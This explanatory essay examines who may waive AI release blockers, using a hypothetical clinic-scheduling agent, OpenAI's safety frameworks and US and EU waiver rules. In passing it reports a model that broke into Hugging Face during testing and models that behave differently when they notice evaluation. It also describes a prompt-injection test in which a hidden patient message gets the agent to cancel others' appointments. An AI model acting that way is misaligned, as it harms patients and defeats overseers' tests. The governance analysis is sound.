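# Release blockers that no one can waive: override authority in AI deployment decisions

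## Release gates, blockers and waivers

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and many decide in advance which results will hold a release back. A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions. A blocker is a finding that stops the release at a gate. In most schemes, someone with enough authority can still grant a waiver (some documents call it an "override"), which is a decision to release the system despite an unresolved blocker. A hard blocker is one that nobody in the organisation may waive. Engineers can remove it only by clearing it, which means fixing the cause and confirming with a new test that it is gone.

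Older engineering fields use much the same vocabulary. NASA's software handbook defines a waiver as a documented authorisation that intentionally releases a project from a requirement already under formal control. By that definition, a team that ships because nobody opened the test report has missed the blocker rather than waived it.

### From test results to a decision

A gate needs a rule for turning many test results into one decision. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) shows why averaging them goes wrong and proposes an alternative, which the author's company builds into its software. The method scores an AI agent from 0 to 100 on each of four things: its behaviour in tests, the instructions and data it works from, the evidence that it complies with the applicable rules, and the organisation's control over it. It then takes the geometric mean of the four scores, which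 one bad score lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, hypothetical scores of 95, 90, 90 and 20 have an ordinary average of about 74 and a geometric mean of about 63.

If the threshold for review is 60, that agent still passes with a control score of 20. Bousetouane therefore caps the final score just below the threshold, perhaps at 59, when any hard-block condition is present, such as a prohibited use or a breach of the limits on the agent's tools. The cap applies however high the other scores are, and the agent cannot pass until someone resolves the problem.

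A gate also needs a rule for missing test results. A fail-closed gate counts a missing, expired or unreadable result as a failure. Bousetouane's cap works this way when a whole category of evidence is absent. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly less strict gate, which an IT consulting firm runs on systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate's four outcomes are promote, manual review, block and "not evaluable". Missing evidence can lead to manual review or "not evaluable", but never to promotion.

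A gate can stop a release that meets the standard, which is a false block, or let through one that does not. Zeloni and colleagues lean towards stopping, because a needless review takes up a consultant's time while an unnoticed fault causes an incident in production. Even so, when they simulated new versions that were worse than the old ones, their stricter setting promoted 22 to 35 per cent of them, compared with 29 to 42 per cent for a naive gate. Waiver rules do not help with faults for which the tests never raise a blocker.

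### One release through four tiers

A hypothetical company has built an agent for doctors' clinics that reads patients' messages and schedules, moves or cancels their appointments. On the Thursday before its planned Monday launch, the test report lists five blockers. The company has four escalation tiers, which are levels of authority that handle disputed releases. Each tier has stated powers to waive blockers.

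The release engineer has the least authority to grant waivers and may waive only faults that annoy people without hurting them. For example, if the agent takes 2.4 seconds to answer and the limit is 2, the engineer can waive the limit for two weeks after attaching the timing logs and showing that the old booking system can be back in service within ten minutes. The engineer records the waiver in a ticket with their name, the version number, the reason and the expiry date.

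The agent gave medical advice in 6 of 400 test conversations, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 100. The case goes to the safety lead, who may waive moderate risks when a tested safeguard keeps the fault from reaching the patient. The safeguard here is a filter outside the model, and it blocks all 299 new samples of such advice that the team gives it. According to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far untested framework for authorising AI systems, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95 per cent confidence. For 299 trials, that bound is 1 per cent.

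Advice would therefore reach a patient in at most about 15 conversations in 100,000, if the samples resemble the agent's real output and the 1.5 per cent from the first test is accurate. The safety lead signs for this residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The record includes the test data, that figure, an expiry date and the condition that the filter stays on. This is still a waiver, because the rule concerned the model's output and the model still produces the advice.

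In the next, more serious blocker, a tester hid an instruction in a patient's message and got the agent to cancel other people's appointments. The executive committee may waive a serious risk, but only for a smaller release than planned. Its members read the tester's own report and a written opinion from the safety lead. The head of sales, whose target depends on launching on Monday, has no vote. The committee allows a launch at three clinics for thirty days, with a receptionist confirming every cancellation. The minutes record the votes, any dissent, the conditions and the end date, and the board receives a copy.

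In 2 of 50 trials, the agent failed to pass a message about chest pain to a nurse. Only the board may waive a finding that could lead to a death, and it must have a report from an outside evaluator and meet with the safety lead present. The directors let the three clinics go ahead on the condition that a nurse also reads every incoming message. The minutes record each director's vote and reasons, and the company's outside auditor receives them.

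One hard blocker remains. The company may not release unless a test shows that no clinic can read another clinic's records. Nobody has found a leak, but the only test result is from last month's version. The gate is fail-closed, so it blocks the release until there is a current result, and the board has no power to waive it. On Friday the engineers run the test on the current version and it passes, which removes the blocker. It was a false block, and clearing it took an afternoon.

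Real schemes require similar paperwork. Under NASA's handbook, a waiver request states the requirement to be waived, its criticality, the scope and duration of the waiver, the justification, the risk and any mitigating factors. The agency expects investigators to review these files after an accident. Srivastava wants every authorisation to have a named authoriser, a date and an expiry, and treats an expired one as no authorisation.

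### Why the power to waive runs upward

In a scheme like this, a disputed finding can go to a higher tier but never to a lower one. The US military similarly reserves decisions about greater risks for more senior officials. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, a programme manager can accept low and medium safety risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer's level, and high risks go to the acquisition executive of the service or agency. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN90-161* (2023) assigns tier numbers to individual requirements. A wing commander can waive a T-3 requirement, where a breach carries only a remote chance of injury or mission failure. The commander of a major command, or a director under that commander, can waive a T-1 requirement, where the risk is strong, but must coordinate with the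 official who approved the publication.

The main reason for the direction is that the people running a launch gain from a release. They have worked towards the date for months, and a waiver lets them meet it. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* repeats an old principle of the agency's engineers: "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". Software teams can enforce this principle automatically. On GitHub, a platform for storing and releasing code, a project can block whoever starts a deployment from also approving it, as GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains. For high-consequence systems, Srivastava goes further and separates the approver from both the business owner and the owner of the evaluation.

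Higher levels can also weigh more interests. The release engineer in the clinic example knows the timing logs, while the board has to think about patients, insurers, regulators and the company's other products. Another team may be relying on a requirement without the knowledge of the people who waive it. A NASA rule would catch this. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, the organisations that agreed to a requirement must agree to its waiver, unless they have formally delegated the decision, and the next level up must be told promptly. Senior people are also easier to hold to account. A director who voted for a waiver is named in the minutes and has duties to people outside the company, which is mostly not true of a junior engineer.

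Senior officials can still delegate authority in advance. Under *NPR 8715.3E*, NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance delegates most decisions on relief from mission assurance requirements to the safety authorities of individual programmes, but keeps decisions in some areas, including orbital debris. The rule that decisions move only upward applies once a particular dispute has begun. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a software version of this rule for routing an AI system's decisions, rather than for releases. The program can move a case from its default tier to a stricter one, but can never lower it.

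A release scheme can let anyone raise a blocker but allow very few people to waive one. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, has a similar asymmetry. Any team member can reduce an AI system's autonomy without formal approval, but increasing it takes at least three, five or eight work cycles, depending on the level, with errors below a threshold throughout.

Each time a decision moves up a level, the people making it see less of the technical detail they need to tell a freak result from a pattern. In the chest-pain case, the tester read fifty conversations, and the safety lead read the two that failed. The committee would have seen a page about those two, and a board that did not insist on the evaluator's report might have read in a single line that the agent handled 96 per cent of emergencies correctly.

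Moving a waiver decision to a higher tier distances it from the launch team's interest in meeting the date, but brings it closer to the company's interest in revenue. An engineer who waives a blocker avoids weekend work, while an executive may gain a bonus, a funding round or a lead over a competitor. Tiers alone do not solve this problem, which is one reason some organisations add independent technical oversight alongside the chain of command. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the agency created its technical authorities, who oversee projects independently, on the recommendation of the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

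### Four ways past a blocker

Waiving the chest-pain finding was the board's choice, but the same finding could have stopped holding up the launch in three other ways.

Engineers could have cleared the blocker by changing the agent to send any message mentioning a symptom straight to a nurse, then confirming that every chest-pain message in a new test set reached one.

The directors waived it instead. The launch is going ahead under conditions, and everyone in the room knows that the agent still loses 2 messages in 50.

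Somebody could have reclassified the finding, which means deciding that it does not count as a blocker after all. For example, a reviewer could have decided that a tight chest after the gym is no emergency and removed the two lost messages from the test, giving the agent a score of 48 out of 48.

Or the company could have amended the rule, which means changing the written requirement that made the finding a blocker. The old rule allowed no lost messages in 50. If the new one allowed 5 per cent, the agent would pass because it loses 4 per cent, even though none of its faults had been fixed since Thursday.

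A ban on waivers removes only the directors' vote. The reviewer can still strike out the two messages, and the company can still rewrite the limit. Banning those as well would be a mistake, because tests and limits are sometimes plainly wrong. Zeloni and colleagues caught a bug in their own test pipeline that silently limited how many documents the judging model saw, and a finding from a pipeline like that ought not to count. The trouble is that a reclassification leaves a record that there was no risk to accept, whereas a waiver would have shown that someone accepted one.

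Software can narrow these routes a little. In the gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe, a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data, will block a release even if someone has set the relevant measure to "observe only". This guards against one kind of reclassification. Thresholds outside the list can still change, but only in a versioned file, and each run saves a snapshot of the version it used, so changes leave a record.

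### Vetoes, software checks and laws

A hard blocker differs from a veto, though people often call it one, because a veto belongs to a person. Under the Department of Defense instruction, for example, a representative of the system's users must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, which comes close to giving that representative a veto. Someone with a veto can stop a release over a danger that no rule foresaw, but can also give in to pressure, or leave and be succeeded by someone more agreeable. No one can waive a hard blocker, but it covers only what the people who wrote it thought to include.

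An automatic check that disables the release button isn't necessarily a hard blocker, because someone may have the authority to bypass it. GitHub (2023) gave administrators a "break glass" power to bypass all the protection rules on a deployment environment and force waiting jobs through. Administrators have this power by default, though a project can switch it off in its settings. A check that an administrator may bypass is an ordinary blocker that the administrator has the authority to waive. A company can also have a hard blocker that exists only as a written rule, with no software to enforce it. An engineer could then ship anyway, but would be breaking the rule, since nobody had the authority to waive it.

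A legal prohibition comes from outside the company, so the directors cannot repeal it, although the company can break it and may be penalized. A hard blocker is the company's own rule, so the board that adopted the one on clinic records can repeal it a week later, unless something outside the board, such as a contract or a regulator, prevents it. When a company says that no one can waive a finding, it therefore normally means that no one inside the company can do so under the current rules.

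The Department of the Air Force marks some requirements T-0, which means that no commander, however senior, can waive them, because they come from a law, an executive order or a Defense Department directive. A unit can still request a waiver through its chain of command to headquarters, which can submit the request to the outside authority that imposed the requirement, such as Congress, the White House or the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

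## Who can overrule a safety finding at AI developers

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on the tests and safeguards a model needs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates such models, lists features that recur in these policies, such as conditions for halting development, oversight inside and outside the company, and plans for updating the policy. A policy can include all of these without settling who makes the final decision after a bad test result. METR also notes that each policy is unique, so one company's answer may not apply at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. OpenAI has stated in writing that its chief executive can overrule a safety finding and that its board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

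### The rules in force at OpenAI

The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. It covers a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. OpenAI wants to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

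A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, for example by giving people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches the Critical level when it could create a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

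OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons: OpenAI had found that Astra, a model then in development, might warrant a Critical rating for its cyberattack capability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. The new version does not seem to have come out by early November. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it linked to its announcement of the 2025 version, and its *Safety* news page lists no newer one between 7 October and 9 November.

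A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. Its bar for harm is lower than the older framework's and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. The older framework still matters more for decisions, since OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the new one.

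### From a bad score to a recommendation

Suppose a new OpenAI model scores above the "indicative threshold" on a test of how well it helps a novice make a known pathogen. OpenAI sets this threshold in advance for each of the automated tests that every covered model takes before deployment, and a score above it suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company.

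If a model scores too high on the automated tests, the group can decide that it has reached High or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or attacks on the model by human experts. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment" that includes how much the group trusts the tests. The framework mentions deciding that a model has not reached High only for models whose automated scores were low enough. But the list of options for high-scoring models begins with "can include", so the group might also be able to decide this about a model that scored too high.

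Here the group rates the model High. OpenAI must then produce a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains. Each safeguard has its own measure and pass mark. Suppose OpenAI has trained the model to refuse requests about pathogens, and the pass mark allows attackers to get round the refusals in 1 attempt in 100, but they succeed in 7.

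Even this failed test does not stop the release by itself, because the group has to judge whether all the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It could decide that monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts makes up for the weak refusals, and recommend release. It could also ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release, perhaps to vetted laboratories only. OpenAI expects the group to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

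In this example, the group finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends holding the model back until engineers fix the refusals. Someone would have to overrule that finding to release the model sooner. The group has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

### The chief executive's decision

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which according to Appendix B has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive can therefore approve the model's release despite its weak refusals, and the advisers cannot block the release by delaying their report.

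In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Appendix B of the framework also lets Leadership accept any residual risk. Even so, if the chief executive agrees that the risk is still too high and releases the model anyway, that decision is a waiver and is hard to reconcile with the promise.

But the chief executive can also disagree with the group and decide that 7 in 100 is good enough given the monitoring. OpenAI has then kept its promise, because the person entitled to decide considers the risk "sufficiently minimized". The chief executive has in effect reclassified the finding, and the same model is released with the same refusals and no waiver on file. Because the framework sets no measure of "sufficiently", a chief executive who wanted to release a model would rarely need to admit to waiving anything.

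The advisers also depend on the person they advise. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms, which it may renew, and appoints the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. It also controls the resources for building safeguards. A member who hopes to be reappointed may therefore have a reason not to object to a launch, though this doesn't show that members hold back.

There is a reasonable case for letting an executive act without a committee, because if the company learns overnight that a model is dangerous, somebody has to be able to withdraw it before the advisers can meet. Appendix B provides a fast track for such emergencies, under which the chair coordinates an immediate reaction with Leadership. But the power to decide without the group is much wider, because it also covers launching a model. OpenAI could let the chief executive stop a model alone and still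 require the group's report before every release.

### What the board can undo

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can review Leadership's decisions and require reports. Under Appendix B, the board as a whole may "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action", though people sometimes describe the committee as able to overturn a launch. As Appendix B is worded, a committee that objected to a release would have to persuade the full board, unless the board had delegated the power to it.

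Appendix B does not require a release to wait for either of them. In the clinic example, only the board could waive a finding of a risk that might lead to a death, and it voted before the launch. At OpenAI, the chief executive can accept a risk of harm to thousands of people, and the release goes ahead unless the board intervenes.

The board also has to know about a decision before it can reverse it. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but does not specifically require anyone to tell it when Leadership rejects a recommendation. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the original 2023 plan, under which the group would send its reviewed reports to Leadership and the board at the same time.

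A late reversal is a particular problem for the harms this framework covers, because one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. If the board reverses the decision a week after launch, the company can cut off access to the model but cannot undo what someone did with it during that week. If the company had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it could not cut off access either.

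### Who decides what is "acceptable"

The acceptance rule in the Frontier Governance Framework looks stricter. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. The rule has no exception for the chief executive. Read alone, it would be a hard blocker, and OpenAI could not release the model with the weak refusals.

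The decision then depends on what counts as "acceptable". OpenAI uses the figure of 50 deaths to define which harms count, but gives no figure for how probable such a harm may be. The company sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of human control over a model. The tiers describe what a model can do, and none of them is unacceptable in itself. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory, and so is OpenAI's approach to models that manipulate people on a large scale.

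OpenAI says that in making the decision, it considers how large and how probable the harm is and how good the safeguards are, and adds "appropriate safety margins". It then explains in writing why the risks are acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts.

The rule does not name the person who accepts the risk. For more detail on deployment decisions, the document refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions. So the chief executive may not release a model with an unacceptable risk, but also decides which risks are unacceptable. Such a rule restrains a chief executive who wants to be consistent or expects to explain the decision later, but it does little to restrain one who sincerely believes the launch is safe, which is probably more common.

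The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the European Union, also oversees these risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not specify whether this board can stop or reverse a release.

The written justification is the most useful part of the rule for anyone checking a decision afterwards. It must state the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. In the example, the chief executive might accept the weak refusals because monitors are believed to catch nearly all the users who get past them. If the monitors later turn out to miss half of those users, the justification no longer holds, and anyone with access to the document can point this out.

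### Reviews before a model leaves the laboratory

A model can cause harm long before its public release, so a gate at that point would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. During internal deployment, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For external deployment, the company adds protections against misuse by the public. The Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations from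 these reviews, and the board's committee oversees them.

These reviews could bring a finding to light early enough to act on it. If testers learn during internal deployment that the refusals fail 7 times in 100, the engineers may have months to fix them instead of a weekend. The reviews do less to settle who can overrule the finding. The group "may" review a determination, so some adverse ones may never reach it, and unless OpenAI has changed Appendix B, Leadership can still make the final decision at every stage.

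In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI also argued that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

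### Judgements and test results

A developer can promise not to deploy a model until it passes a particular test, or until someone is satisfied with it. OpenAI's main promises are of the second kind. It will not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risks, or any model whose residual risk is above "acceptable" levels. Neither framework has a rule that blocks release if, say, a model's refusals fail in more than 1 attempt in 100. Test scores inform a judgement, and the person making it can decide how much they count.

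The Preparedness Framework comes closest to a hard blocker in its guideline for Critical models, which is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But the halt still depends on OpenAI's judgement. It begins when OpenAI determines that a model is Critical and ends when OpenAI has specified what the standard requires. If that takes an amendment to the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and Leadership decides, as with a launch.

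A Critical rating does not by itself bar OpenAI from releasing a model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that the company had released a model with that rating to a small group of vetted customers.

Other rules depend on facts that an auditor could check, whatever the chief executive thinks of the risk. Every covered model must take the automated tests before deployment, and staff must use multi-factor authentication to reach a High model. Since August 2026, OpenAI has also required a new monitoring system during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as its Sol model. As Constantin describes it, the system samples every token, or fragment of text, that the model processes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and requires about 20 per cent more computing. These rules cover how the company tests and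 guards a model, but not what it must do when the results are bad.

OpenAI has a serious argument for keeping judgement in the process. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, points out that nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, so all tests are proxies. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI studied models that often "metagame", roughly meaning that they adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a hard limit on that test score could have wrongly blocked releases. The scores were still informative, since models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use.

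Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get the model to do more.

All this is a good reason not to release a model on good scores alone, but a weaker reason to let an executive set aside a bad score. OpenAI has already classed models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It could extend the same caution to releases by allowing judgement to add a blocker but not to remove one that a test has raised. This would wrongly block some releases, and the company would need a way to correct a faulty test without deleting the result.

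### What anyone else would find out

OpenAI promises to publish certain information about major deployments, including any that the chief executive approves against the group's advice. This covers the scope of its tests, the results for each kind of capability, its reasoning for the decision and any other decisive context. For a model beyond the High threshold, it also describes the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property.

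OpenAI does not promise to disclose that the Safety Advisory Group recommended a different decision. The company could publish an accurate account of why the chief executive thought the safeguards were good enough without revealing that its own advisers disagreed. It must, however, publicly acknowledge any decision to lower its safeguards because a rival has released a riskier system, and it must publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. An executive who rewrote the rule for accepting safeguards would therefore have to tell the public, but one who interpreted "acceptable" loosely would not have to reveal the advisers' objection.

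OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations of the framework. The chief executive therefore has some reason to expect that colleagues will hear about a rejected recommendation, though only if they think to ask.

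Accounts differ on who at OpenAI now looks for these risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In November OpenAI brought in four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but many of the article's points come from the published announcements. OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one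 it proposed in October.

Outside assessors may find problems that OpenAI's own staff have missed or grown used to, but Mother Jones reports no term that would let them delay a release. An adverse finding from Apollo would therefore presumably go to the chief executive for a decision, just like one from OpenAI's own testers. The table shows this chain of decisions under each of the two frameworks.

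| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds | OpenAI's testers, with outside evaluators if OpenAI thinks a model needs them and they are available | OpenAI's testers, with optional input from outside experts |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group, and outside experts where available |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Not named in the rule, which leaves it to Appendix B: chief executive or a designee |
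| Who can reverse | The board | The board, under Appendix B; OpenAI Ireland's directors have oversight in the EU but no stated power to reverse |
| What non-deployment rests on | A judgement that safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A judgement that the risk is above "acceptable" levels |
| Must OpenAI publish a waiver? | No stated duty; it publishes its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions | No stated duty; it documents a justification and publishes details of its risk assessment |
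| Is any finding beyond the chief executive? | No; the halt for Critical models comes closest | No; the rule has no exception, but the chief executive decides what is acceptable |

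## Which waivers governments allow and which they forbid

OpenAI's chief executive can accept a safety risk because OpenAI's own rules allow it. A government can take that decision away from a company, or give it to a named official who must write down a reason. Governments have set more such rules for their own use of AI than for the companies that build the most capable models. Their outright bans usually cover uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, rather than the release of a model that did badly in a test.

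### High-impact AI in US agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). They are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and keep it under human oversight. The agency must also collect feedback and, where appropriate, let people appeal. If the system does not comply, the agency must stop using it.

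Each agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a specific system. The officer must first assess the risks of that system in its setting and determine in writing that following the practice would either increase the risk to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

Suppose a disaster agency wants a model to rank damaged houses from aerial photographs after a hurricane, so that inspectors reach the worst ones first. Proper testing would take three weeks. The officer could reasonably compare the risks and write that waiting would endanger more people than some errors in the ranking. The ground about agency operations is looser, because an officer could use it even for a system that more testing would make safer, if the delay did enough damage to the agency's work.

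The officer may not delegate the decision. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must send OMB its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, as far as law and policy allow, or state that it has none. The officer reviews a waiver when conditions change significantly and recertifies it every year. But a waiver can be renewed any number of times, OMB has no part in deciding whether to grant it, and an agency that grants a bad one mainly risks embarrassment.

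M-25-21 also covers reclassification, which most schemes neglect. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must explain this in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of that decision too. This makes the change public, unlike in the clinic example, where a reviewer could strike two lost messages from the test without anyone outside finding out.

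Pilot programmes are also exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. OMB does not define "limited", and the duty to publish covers waivers and determinations but not pilot certificates.

A bigger weakness is that the chief AI officer, who can waive the tests, is responsible for promoting the agency's adoption of AI as well as managing its risks, and so has a reason to want the system in use. Someone who did not work on the system must review its impact assessment, but that reviewer only comments, and the officer can waive the assessment itself.

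M-25-21 still appears to be in force, since the Department of Homeland Security cited it when revising its own AI directive in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department still prohibits relying solely on AI output to arrest or search people, seize property, impose civil penalties or deny benefits. But a new clause lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses", after documenting the technical and operational reasons. The waiver must comply with law, regulation and government-wide policy.

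The department's directive also covers its intelligence offices and national security systems, which OMB's minimum practices do not cover. M-25-21 would therefore not require the department to report a waiver for those offices or systems to OMB or the public.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a senior review of many weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once switched on. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

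The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A legal review is still required. Urgent need is not evidence that the weapon works, and it may make undetected faults more likely because there has been less time to find them. The department's testing rules are separate from the senior review, but after a waiver the three officials no longer have to agree that the weapon is ready.

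Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole that the department kept from the 2012 version. There is little public evidence about its use. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that did had received a waiver. Outsiders could tell which if the department had to publish its waivers or declare that it had none, as civilian agencies must.

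Exemptions may let more weapons through than waivers do. A weapon does not need the senior review if, for example, it defends a base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision and attacks only objects, not people. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that guidance requires programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, so there is at least an internal record. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons.

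The waiver may already be changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask the defense secretary how the department would protect against the risks of a rapid revision if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the department had disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

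The deadline for the update was 3 September. No new version seems to be public, so the 2023 wording is still the best available guide to the waiver.

### Bans and temporary permits in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. No company or national authority may waive these prohibitions, but the Act itself makes exceptions to some of them. For instance, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

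The most elaborate exception lets police use live facial recognition in public places, but only to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The member state must have passed a law permitting it, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop and delete the data.

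This differs from a waiver for urgent need. The legislators set the permitted purposes in advance, so a police chief cannot use the system for any other purpose, however good the reason. The judge who applies the list has no stake in the operation.

But most of Article 5 has no such check before release. One of the practices it prohibits is manipulating people in a way that is likely to cause significant harm, and a company decides for itself whether its product does this. If it wrongly decides that the product doesn't, a national authority can act only after finding out. The fine can then reach €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

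Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows a waiver for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Before selling one, the provider must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A national market surveillance authority may let a specific system into use before that assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life, health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure.

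The permit is valid only in that country and for a limited period, and the assessment must continue in the meantime. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission then finds the permit unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. In an urgent case, police and civil protection agencies can start using a system without a permit, but they must apply for one during or soon after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

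Even then, the authority may grant a permit only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 therefore waives the procedure but not the requirements. A system whose assessment is unfinished can qualify, but one that has demonstrably failed should not. A release scheme could make the same distinction and set different override powers for missing and bad results. In the clinic example, the board cannot release the agent without a current test for leaked records, whereas an Article 46 authority could do so if other evidence persuaded it that the records were safe.

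It is unclear how the authority should reach that conclusion before anyone has finished the assessment meant to establish it. The Act does not specify how much evidence is enough or how long a "limited period" may last. Nobody has much experience with this either, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### Risk acceptance in the EU's code of practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. The Commission published a Code of Practice in 2025 to help their developers comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it meets its legal duties in some other way.

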